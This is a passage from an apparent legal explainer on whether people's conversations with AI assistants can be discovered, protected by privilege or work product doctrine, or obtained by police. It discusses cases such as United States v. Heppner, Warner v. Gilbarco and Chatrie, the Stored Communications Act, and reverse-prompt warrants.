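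R.K.C. wrote that message after he had sued, when he could no longer safely delete anything relevant to his claim. An employee who is about to sue is in the same position. The simplest course is to leave her chat history alone, switch off any automatic deletion, and let her lawyer decide what the employer is entitled to see. Moving to temporary chats might not help, because Google's employees also used a setting that erased relevant messages on a timer, and a judge might see little difference. If she talks to a friend instead, there will be no log, but the employer's lawyers can still ask both of them under oath what she said.

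## Whether AI conversations can be protected by legal privilege

A person who receives a valid request for relevant chats can still withhold any that are privileged. The employee who asked an AI assistant whether her performance plan looked like retaliation was asking a legal question, but attorney-client privilege almost certainly doesn't cover the answer, because no lawyer took part. She has a better chance with work product protection, which several American judges extended to AI chats in 2026, though the year's best-known ruling rejected both protections.

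### United States v. Heppner

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and hiring lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defences and what he might argue about the facts and the law. His lawyers had not suggested this. That autumn prosecutors charged him with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

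Heppner's lawyers claimed the documents were privileged. They said he had typed in things they had told him, had written the reports to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside unread until a judge decided. Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled for the prosecutors on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). He believed no American court had faced the question before.

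Rakoff applied a test under which attorney-client privilege protects communications that were between a client and a lawyer, were meant to be confidential and were kept so, and were made to get or give legal advice. He found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these three requirements and perhaps all of them.

The first element failed because Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had compared prompts to text typed into an online word processor, where it doesn't matter that the software isn't a lawyer. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

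On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy from February 2025. The policy stated that the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". It also stated that Anthropic might disclose personal data in connection with a dispute or lawsuit, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and cited the January 2026 order on ChatGPT logs, which held that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

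Rakoff found the third element a closer call. Because Heppner acted alone, Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it had replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards made no difference, because sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

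Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional working as the lawyers' agent, whose conversations with a client can be privileged.

The judge also wrote in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged because it came from his lawyers, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This could affect many more people than the rest of the opinion. On this reasoning, a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot to get a plain English version could lose the privilege in the advice itself.

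Rakoff also rejected work-product protection. He assumed that Heppner had prepared the documents because he expected a prosecution, but held that this was not enough. The precedents he followed protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner's lawyers admitted that they had not directed him. They also conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, although they affected it later. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a party's own preparation without requiring a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed because he thinks the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

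### Litigants without lawyers

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Michigan protected a litigant's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment suit against Gilbarco and Vontier, and the companies demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Judge Anthony Patti refused because they had asked after the deadline and he thought the material irrelevant or barely relevant. He also held that Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) protected it. That rule covers documents prepared for a lawsuit "by another party or its representative", so a party's own documents can qualify even without a lawyer.

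The companies argued that Warner had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Whether a disclosure waives a protection depends on the protection's purpose. Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and lawyer tell each other in confidence, so a client who voluntarily repeats it to any outsider generally gives up the privilege. Work product protection keeps a party's preparation from the other side. Showing a draft argument to a friend doesn't defeat that purpose, so a party waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

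Warner kept her protection because her material went to OpenAI, which was not her adversary and was unlikely to pass it to her former employer unless a court forced it to. Patti added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", but he could have reached the same result even if he had treated OpenAI as an ordinary outsider.

Rakoff did not need to apply this test because he held that Heppner's reports were not work product. The two rulings therefore differ on whose preparation the doctrine protects, not on whether using a chatbot waives that protection.

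Patti ruled against Warner on other points. He made her sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor, so the companies could seek what she had told her therapists but not her litigation work with ChatGPT. He also refused to give her two internal investigation reports, remarking that each side wanted the other's thought processes while shielding its own.

In *Morgan v. V2X* (D. Colo., March 2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that work product protection could cover AI-assisted preparation by a litigant without a lawyer. Archie Morgan was suing V2X, his former employer, for discrimination and retaliation. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using and to restrict its use on the company's confidential documents. The drafters of the work product rule had extended the protection in 1970 to material prepared by or for a party, after some courts had limited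 it to lawyers' work.

She gave two reasons for not following Rakoff. Heppner's case was criminal, while Morgan's fell under the civil rules. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone who represents himself is both party and advocate. She added that nearly all electronic communication now passes through a company's systems, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited confidentiality. She thought chatbot users might have an even stronger claim to confidentiality than email users, because many chatbots are designed to encourage people to share information.

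Braswell still ordered Morgan to name any AI platform he had used with V2X's confidential material, since he hadn't shown how a product's name would reveal his strategy. She also barred both sides from putting such material into an AI tool unless they had a contract with these terms:

- The provider may not store or use the inputs to train or improve its model.
- The provider may not disclose the inputs to anyone else, except where this is essential to delivering the service.
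- Any outsider that does receive them must accept obligations at least as protective as the court's order.
- The user can have the provider remove or delete all the confidential material on request.

The user also has to keep written proof of these terms. A personal ChatGPT or Claude account would probably not qualify even with training switched off, because the provider's policies allow it to disclose chats for other reasons. Braswell acknowledged that her order would exclude most free and cheap tools and that this disadvantages people without lawyers. She thought the risk to confidential documents was real, but left Morgan free to use AI on everything else.

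### The other side's documents

Work product protection covers a litigant's own thinking, but it doesn't permit her to upload documents that her opponent handed over under a protective order. If the employee sues and receives colleagues' confidential personnel files under such an order, the court could penalise her for asking a chatbot to summarise them.

Some judges go further than Braswell. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas pollution case, the court banned the use of public AI tools on any document exchanged in discovery, confidential or not. The court accepted that retrieving data from such tools is "practically impossible". That is fair when a model has already trained on a document, but somewhat overstated for an ordinary chat, which the user can normally delete.

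AI agents that work on a user's own computer raise a further problem, because the user may not think of them as receiving anything. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case that Airbnb brought against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. The protective order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify certain safeguards. Tillman kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own hard drive, let OpenAI's Codex work in it, and told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded."

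On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submission. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had admitted that he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. Few users of commercial AI services could certify this, so a clause like this one may be almost impossible to satisfy without a contract that specifies how the provider retains and backs up data.

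### Rulings since March 2026

Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, so their cases left open whether a party with a lawyer could claim the same protection. On 3 June 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court held in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* that it could. He read the plaintiff's withheld ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and Dorfman found that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection.

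Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that Dorfman still ordered the plaintiff to hand over pages that were not genuine work product and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. They call Rakoff's decision the "lone outlier". That label slightly overstates the case for protection, because all these decisions come from trial courts and none binds judges elsewhere. But *Tate* does weaken one of Braswell's two distinctions. If a represented company can protect chats that a non-lawyer wrote, whether a client or a lawyer wrote them matters less than the wording of the civil rules.

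The next day, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County ruled on a subpoena sent directly to a provider. John Recchio, who was defending himself in a business dispute, had used ChatGPT to prepare his filings. His opponents asked OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers behind them, along with any chats mentioning the plaintiffs or the claims. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena because she found Braswell's reasoning persuasive. She added little reasoning of her own, but the ruling shows that work product protection can block a request to the provider even where the Stored Communications Act might not.

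New York protects material only if it was prepared solely for litigation. Even then, an opponent may obtain it by showing substantial need and an inability to get the equivalent without undue hardship. Federal courts make a similar exception. The employee's question about retaliation might be protected if she expected to sue when she asked it. Her question about chest pains probably would not be, because she asked it to learn about her health.

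To claim work product protection for a chat from 1 March, she must say that she already expected a lawsuit that day. That expectation would normally also have created a duty to preserve the chat, so the claim would make it hard to defend deleting the chat on 10 March.

Expert witnesses get less protection because they have to disclose the basis for their opinions. In May, a magistrate judge ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, which was suing Shell, to produce the AI prompts its expert had used to analyse documents. The foundation objected, partly on the grounds that the prompts didn't exist, and the district court suspended the order, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that by early December a district judge had held that prompts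 an expert's team uses to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts in that case.

### Does a privacy policy destroy confidentiality?

Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy has drawn the most criticism. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree that Heppner should have lost, since a client who googles his legal problem or asks a knowledgeable friend gets no privilege either. But they think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer.

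Their main objection is that Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal cloud services have terms similar to Anthropic's. Lawyers routinely keep privileged files on such services, and the American Bar Association's ethics guidance allows them to send client information electronically if they take reasonable care. Courts have also protected emails despite unfavourable policies, as New Jersey's Supreme Court did in *Stengart*. In 2024 the federal appeals court that reviews Rakoff's decisions held that a user could still reasonably expect his emails to be private from the government despite Google's terms. If a privacy policy were enough to destroy confidentiality, many documents that clients prepare online for their lawyers would be at risk.

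Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. They accept that cloud services have comparable terms but argue that training makes AI different, because a model might later reproduce an unusual combination of names and events that a user had typed. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from several models, but Langan and colleagues themselves describe the risk as theoretical. Requiring zero risk would also rule out privilege for email, which hackers can steal.

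The training argument also depends on the user's settings, and Rakoff did not discuss which settings Heppner had chosen. The privacy policy played no part in how the government got the documents, since the FBI found them in Heppner's home.

The other defence is that an assistant takes part in the conversation. It composes replies, and some assistants remember what a user told them in earlier sessions. JD Supra's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?* reports that Rakoff said at the February hearing that the AI should be treated like a "person" when deciding waiver, though his written opinion does not put it that way. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes AI tools for courts, answered in an April article that this anthropomorphises the software, because Claude cannot testify or decide to betray a secret. Langan and colleagues reply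 that a system with memory can still reproduce what it learned, and that compelling it to do so is much like compelling testimony.

Both sides focus too much on the machine. Anthropic is the outsider that can read the chat, disclose it or receive a subpoena for it, as Google is with email. The record is not less confidential just because the machine replies conversationally.

The critics' comparison with email also has a limit. An email between client and lawyer is privileged because one of them is a lawyer, and the question is whether Google's role as carrier removes the privilege. Heppner's chats involved no lawyer, so they weren't privileged in the first place. The comparison works much better for a client who pastes in her lawyer's letter. She is using the software to understand privileged advice, as she might use an email service to receive it, and Rakoff's footnote seems wrong to treat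 that as waiving privilege.

Curl and Kshirsagar also argue that the ruling does the most harm to people who cannot pay for human help. A client can speak to her lawyer through an interpreter without losing the privilege, but legal interpreters charge $50 to $150 an hour, and forensic accountants charge $300 to $500. A client who uses AI to translate or to organise her records could lose protection that a richer client keeps. Work-product protection won't help her if she wants advice on a contract or a tax question and no lawsuit is expected. This is a strong objection to Rakoff's view of confidentiality but a weaker one to his result, because a poor client who asks a friend for legal advice has no privilege either.

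Under this proposal, judges would ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This test would protect the pasted letter but not Heppner's own research.

### Workplace accounts and lawyers' instructions

Much of the legal commentary on Heppner advises companies to use business accounts. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) suggests the outcome might have been different with an enterprise tool that kept users' inputs confidential. The National Law Review describes the ruling as based on consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction. But a business contract addresses only one of the three elements of privilege, and Rakoff thought the absence of a lawyer was enough on its own to defeat it. The table shows how courts might rule on each element,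 though only the first column is based on an actual ruling.

| Element | Personal account, client's own idea | Business account, client's own idea | Business account, on a lawyer's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between client and lawyer | No | No | Possibly, if the tool counts as the lawyer's agent |
| Confidential | No, under Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy | Probably, against outsiders | Probably, against outsiders |
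| For legal advice | No, though a closer call | Doubtful | Probably |

The idea that a tool could be a lawyer's agent comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which Rakoff cited. The federal appeals court in New York held that a client's conversations with an accountant employed by a law firm could be privileged if the accountant was helping the lawyer understand the client's affairs, but not if the client wanted the accountant's own advice. By analogy, a lawyer who tells the employee to use an AI tool to put her emails about the performance plan in date order has a reasonable argument for privilege. If the lawyer tells her to ask the tool whether she has a case, the argument is much weaker because she is seeking advice from the tool. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

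Lawyers' own use of AI is more likely to be protected. The law firm Dechert cites *Concord* (2025) as authority that prompts and AI settings can be attorney work product. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) concludes that the cases depend less on the technology than on who wrote the prompts, for what purpose and under what terms of service.

For an employee in a dispute with her employer, a workplace account is the worst choice, however good the contract with the AI provider, because the employer may be able to read it. If she uses the company's Copilot on her own lawyer's instructions, the company can argue under the *Asia Global* factors that her conversations were never confidential from it. If she uses the account to help the company's lawyers, any privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it without her consent.

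### The proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, Sam Altman proposed something like an "AI privilege", writing on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A month later he said on a podcast that people used ChatGPT as a therapist and life coach, and that OpenAI could be required to produce those conversations in a lawsuit.

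There is a serious argument for extending privilege to AI conversations. Privileges exist because people won't speak frankly to lawyers or therapists if courts can demand the conversation, and many people now take the same problems to a chatbot because they can't afford a professional. The proposal would also benefit OpenAI by giving it a new ground for refusing to hand over logs that publishers want as evidence against it.

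In *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff quoted, law professor Ira Robbins argues that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. An AI assistant owes no such duties, and excluding relevant evidence makes it harder for a court to find the truth. But a licence cannot be essential, since American law also protects confidences between spouses, and lawmakers could impose duties of confidentiality on providers in return for a privilege. Without such duties, Altman's comparison is hard to accept, because a doctor may not use a patient's symptoms to choose advertisements.

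Treating chatbots like these professionals would also protect users less than the comparison suggests. Warner had to sign releases for her therapists' records even though the therapists had professional duties. Patients who sue over their mental or physical health often lose protection for the relevant records. An employee who claimed that retaliation had made her ill could therefore have to disclose her chats about chest pains even if the law treated the chatbot as a doctor. Conversations with a lawyer lose their privilege when the client seeks help with a crime, so an AI privilege would need a similar exception to keep evidence like the Tumbler Ridge logs available.

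Federal judges could create an AI privilege without Congress, because the rules of evidence let them develop privileges case by case. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapists, partly because all 50 states had already adopted some version of it. No state appears to have enacted one for AI conversations, and no prominent bill in Congress seems to propose one. A judge asked to recognise an AI privilege today would therefore have little of the support that the Supreme Court had in 1996.

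## Police and government access

Without a legal privilege for conversations with AI assistants, investigators can use what a suspect told an assistant if they obtain it lawfully. The legal authority they need depends on whether they search the suspect's phone or go to the provider. Suppose somebody smashes the windscreen of the manager's car on the night of 14 March 2026 and the police suspect the employee. Her questions to the assistant about him from 1 March might show a grudge. She deleted the chat on 10 March, but the provider may still have a copy until 9 April.

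### How investigators obtain a chat

Police can often read chats on a suspect's own phone. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), they generally need a warrant to search it, even after an arrest, unless the owner consents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave police the passcode and permission to search, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to exclude evidence against the man accused of starting the Palisades Fire, including ChatGPT images of a burning city found on his phone (Clough, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*, 2026).

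Deleting a chat or making it temporary protects the employee better against a search of her phone than against a demand to the provider.

A provider may erase a chat before the police have enough evidence for a warrant. The Stored Communications Act therefore lets the police tell a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve existing records for 90 days, and to extend this for another 90. If they sent OpenAI such a request about the employee on 20 March, it would have to keep its copy of her deleted chat until 18 June, or until 16 September with an extension. Christakis warns that these requests "quietly defeat" the delete button and temporary chats, but they work only if they arrive before the provider has erased the chat.

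The police need stronger evidence to get more sensitive records. The table is based on the assumption that the Act applies to chatbots, which is disputed.

| Method | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Relevance to an investigation | Name, contact and payment details, login times, internet addresses |
| Court order under the Act | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material | Other account records, but not the text of chats |
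| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, with a precise description of what they want | Prompts, answers and uploaded files |

Probable cause means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in the place the police want to search. A subpoena requires much less, and some agencies can issue one themselves. IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has sent those companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify people who criticised ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A judge considers such a subpoena only if the company refuses and the department goes to court. A subpoena to an AI provider could reveal who owns an account even if it could not get the chats.

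The text of the 1986 Act still lets the government obtain some stored messages without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that this was unconstitutional for emails. Large providers, including OpenAI, have since generally insisted on warrants for message content. OpenAI (2025) also requires each request to identify the account unambiguously and specify the records and period it covers. EFF thinks Anthropic should state its position on warrants more precisely.

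Users can ask a court to block a warrant if they know about it. In June 2026 a securities-fraud defendant named Kim tried to block one for his ChatGPT records, arguing that they would reveal privileged communications with his lawyer, according to Inner City Press (2026). Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond to the warrant while she considered his request. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that she then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. Many suspects never get this chance, because a judge can order the provider to keep a warrant secret.

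### From bank records to phone locations

Providers could change their policies, and Congress could change the Act, so users would have more secure protection if the Fourth Amendment itself required a warrant for their chats. Whether it does depends on how broadly the third-party doctrine still applies.

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

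The court declined to extend the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. It held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more about him than cheques would, and he could hardly avoid creating them, because modern life requires a phone. The court described its ruling as narrow, so lower courts disagreed about what else it covered.

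The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) were less favourable to the defendant. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant telling Google to find phones that had been within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Google gave the police anonymised data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

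The government argued that Chatrie had no claim because the data covered only two hours and he had chosen to switch Location History on. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information the police obtain. She also rejected the argument about choice, because almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something. In her view a person does not give up privacy against the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

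The ruling did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and it will probably not help Chatrie. American courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be defective, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the evidence will be admitted in this case too.

### Whether *Chatrie* protects AI chats

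The best argument for giving chat histories the same protection as Location History draws on Kagan's description of Location History as a personal journal that users consult and can edit. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. A chat history fits this description at least as well. The employee wrote the prompts, can reread and delete the conversation, and would be surprised to learn that the police could treat it as OpenAI's.

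Chats can also reveal more than location data. Two hours of location data might show that the employee visited a cardiologist, while her chat would show why she went and what she feared. Suarez and Mieczkowski combine *Chatrie* with *Warshak*, the email case. *Warshak* protects the content of what people write, and they use *Chatrie* to answer the objection that people give up that protection by using an online service.

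Four other justices agreed with Kagan's reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for Chatrie on a different ground that may help chatbot users even more. He would drop the expectation-of-privacy test and ask whether the government searched someone's "papers" or "effects". He thought Location History was Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it and because Google's agreement called it his information. Consumer chatbots usually give users similar control over their chat history.

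However, the court's holding mentions only location information. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Google searches and Amazon purchases "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine" and that the decision ostensibly left this unchanged. A judge who wanted to treat prompts like Google searches could quote him. But Alito was complaining that the limit to location data would not last, so his dissent is at least as useful to someone arguing that chats are protected.

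A second argument is that people disclose chats more deliberately than locations. Location History ran in the background, often without the user thinking about it, whereas someone who asks an AI assistant about chest pains writes the question and sends it to a company's software to get a reply. However, people also write emails and calendar entries deliberately, and Kagan treated both as private.

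The provider's role in the conversation is a more serious difficulty. An email company mostly carries messages between other people, but an AI provider processes the prompt to answer it and may train a model on it. Alito stressed that the bank in *Miller* was a party to a business relationship with its customer, not a neutral keeper of his papers, and OpenAI looks more like that bank than an email company does. A court could also compare the assistant to a friend who is free to repeat what he hears. But Google was not a neutral keeper either, because it used location data to target advertisements, and this did not persuade the majority. The comparison with a friend also assumes that somebody at OpenAI read the conversation, which is usually untrue.

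Search histories are the closest older comparison, and state courts disagree about them. Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in them under the state constitution in *People v. Seymour* (2023). According to Fallon, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally lack a reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The later decision in *Chatrie* makes the reasoning in *Kurtz* harder to defend.

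Protection could also depend on how the service is designed. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* recounts a privacy conference panel, held before the decision, where lawyers argued that chats deserve protection but warned that courts might disagree when an assistant passes them to plug-ins or other companies' agents. An employee who connects her assistant to five other services would have a weaker case than one who only types into it.

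The argument for protection is stronger overall. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as his own or the more it reveals about him, and private chats fit both descriptions. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, a summary of his discussion with two other law professors, privacy scholar Solove (2026) says that *Chatrie* dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. The doctrine survives, however, because *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law, and courts could read *Chatrie* narrowly, as many did with *Carpenter*.

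No federal court seems to have decided whether police need a warrant to get chatbot conversations. The Congressional Research Service knew of no such ruling in May 2026, and the judge in Kim's case did not need to decide the question. Rakoff found in *Heppner* that a Claude user could not expect confidentiality, but that finding concerned privilege and came before *Chatrie*. Investigators may delay an answer by continuing to get warrants, because a judge reviewing a valid warrant has little reason to decide whether the police needed it.

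### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot

The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public, as a cloud-storage company does. Congress wrote both definitions in 1986 for companies that handled other people's messages and files.

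An AI provider handles a user's messages and also runs the software that answers them, so it may count as their recipient. The Act lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of either the sender or the intended recipient. If OpenAI is the recipient of every prompt, it can arguably consent to disclosure itself, and the Act would hardly restrict it. The second category's rules on content apply only where the provider is not allowed to access messages for purposes beyond storage or processing, and a user who lets OpenAI train on her chats has arguably allowed such access.

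Pfefferkorn replies that courts have dealt with a similar arrangement for more than 20 years. They have treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and information typed into online forms as "contents", the category the Act protects most. She cites two surveillance-law experts, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt does not need a second person to qualify.

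The government's position is unclear. A federal agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in Maine in 2025 cited the Act. Pfefferkorn reads this as a sign that the government thinks the Act applies, but she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

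Pfefferkorn's reading seems right for an ordinary saved chat, which the provider stores so the user can return to it. The argument that OpenAI is the recipient is harder to dismiss. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel also thought the Act probably applies, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because of the Act's outdated definitions. Judge Corley's ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs did not settle the question.

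If courts decide that the Act does not apply, the police could try to get the text of chats with an ordinary subpoena. The user would then depend on the Fourth Amendment and on the provider's willingness to refuse. But providers would no longer have to obey police preservation requests under the Act.

The Fourth Amendment is also more useful than the Act to a suspect who wants to keep a chat out of a trial, because the Act does not require courts to exclude evidence that the government obtained by violating it.

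### Reverse-prompt warrants

A reverse warrant lets police start with a record and find out whose it is, whereas most warrants are for the records of someone they already suspect. The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* was one kind of reverse warrant. Police have also asked Google who searched for particular words, and they use a reverse-prompt warrant to find out who typed particular words into a chatbot.

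The Maine case seems to be the only publicly documented example so far. Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several hidden websites that distributed child sexual abuse material. While talking to an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless exchanges, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant that described the user by this prompt, its approximate date (18 April 2025) and the answers he had received. It required OpenAI to hand over his name, login details and other identifying information. Pfefferkorn (2025) reports in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI apparently sent back a spreadsheet and that the government has since arrested a suspect.

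Pfefferkorn thinks that this warrant was properly limited because it targeted one person investigators already had good reason to suspect. The warrant was also very unlikely to identify the wrong account, because a chatbot rarely gives two people the same long reply. A warrant based on a common question would carry a much higher risk of that mistake.

If the police had no suspect for the smashed windscreen, they might ask OpenAI to identify everyone in the town who mentioned windscreens to ChatGPT in the previous week. The list would include people with cracked glass, someone drafting an insurance claim and perhaps the culprit. The innocent people on it would have to trust the police to recognise that their questions were innocent. If the police were investigating something said at a protest, or an illegal abortion, simply being on the list could harm someone.

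After somebody planted pipe bombs near the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington in January 2021, Google cooperated with several warrants. In 2023 it opposed a warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two buildings, calling it "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). The public learned of the dispute three years later, when a court unsealed the records.

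Courts have not settled whether geofence warrants are constitutional. *United States v. Smith*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision unrelated to the 1979 case, held that they are "general warrants", the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. *Chatrie* left their validity to the lower courts. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the later stages of the search in *Chatrie* were unlawful. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 people, and cut the list only because Google insisted.

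OpenAI could be a similar obstacle. Its policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which fits the Sherlock Holmes warrant better than a demand for everyone who mentioned windscreens. But a policy doesn't override a valid court order, so OpenAI would have to challenge such a demand in court. It could also cite *Seymour*, in which the Colorado court said judges should examine warrants for search histories with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of expression. Prompts are usually more expressive than searches, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

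### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, according to the transparency reports that Pfefferkorn cites. That is very few for a service that had about 800 million weekly users when she wrote in October 2025. The count is now two years old, and the publicity around the Maine warrant has probably encouraged other investigators to request user data.

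Such requests can grow quickly once police learn that a company can answer them. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. At their peak, they made up over a quarter of all US warrants Google received. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

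Transparency reports count only government requests to the provider, so they omit chats that police read on a suspect's phone. They also don't show how many people each request covered unless the provider reports this separately. EFF wants AI companies to regularly publish the number of requests they receive, including the number of bulk orders, and to warn users before handing over their data so that users can object.

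### Canada and the European Union

Canadian police have similar tools. According to Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, an officer with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence can order a company to preserve data without a judge's approval. To obtain the data, police need a production order from a judge or justice, who must find reasonable grounds to believe that an offence took place and that the data will provide evidence of it. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, sees a strong argument that the Canadian Charter protects chats, because the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised privacy interests in text messages and internet addresses, but she knows of no appeal court that has decided the question.

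An investigator in one EU country who wanted data from a company in another country usually had to ask that country's authorities, which could take months. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 18 August 2026, lets investigators in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. It covers companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data. A provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Investigators can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30.

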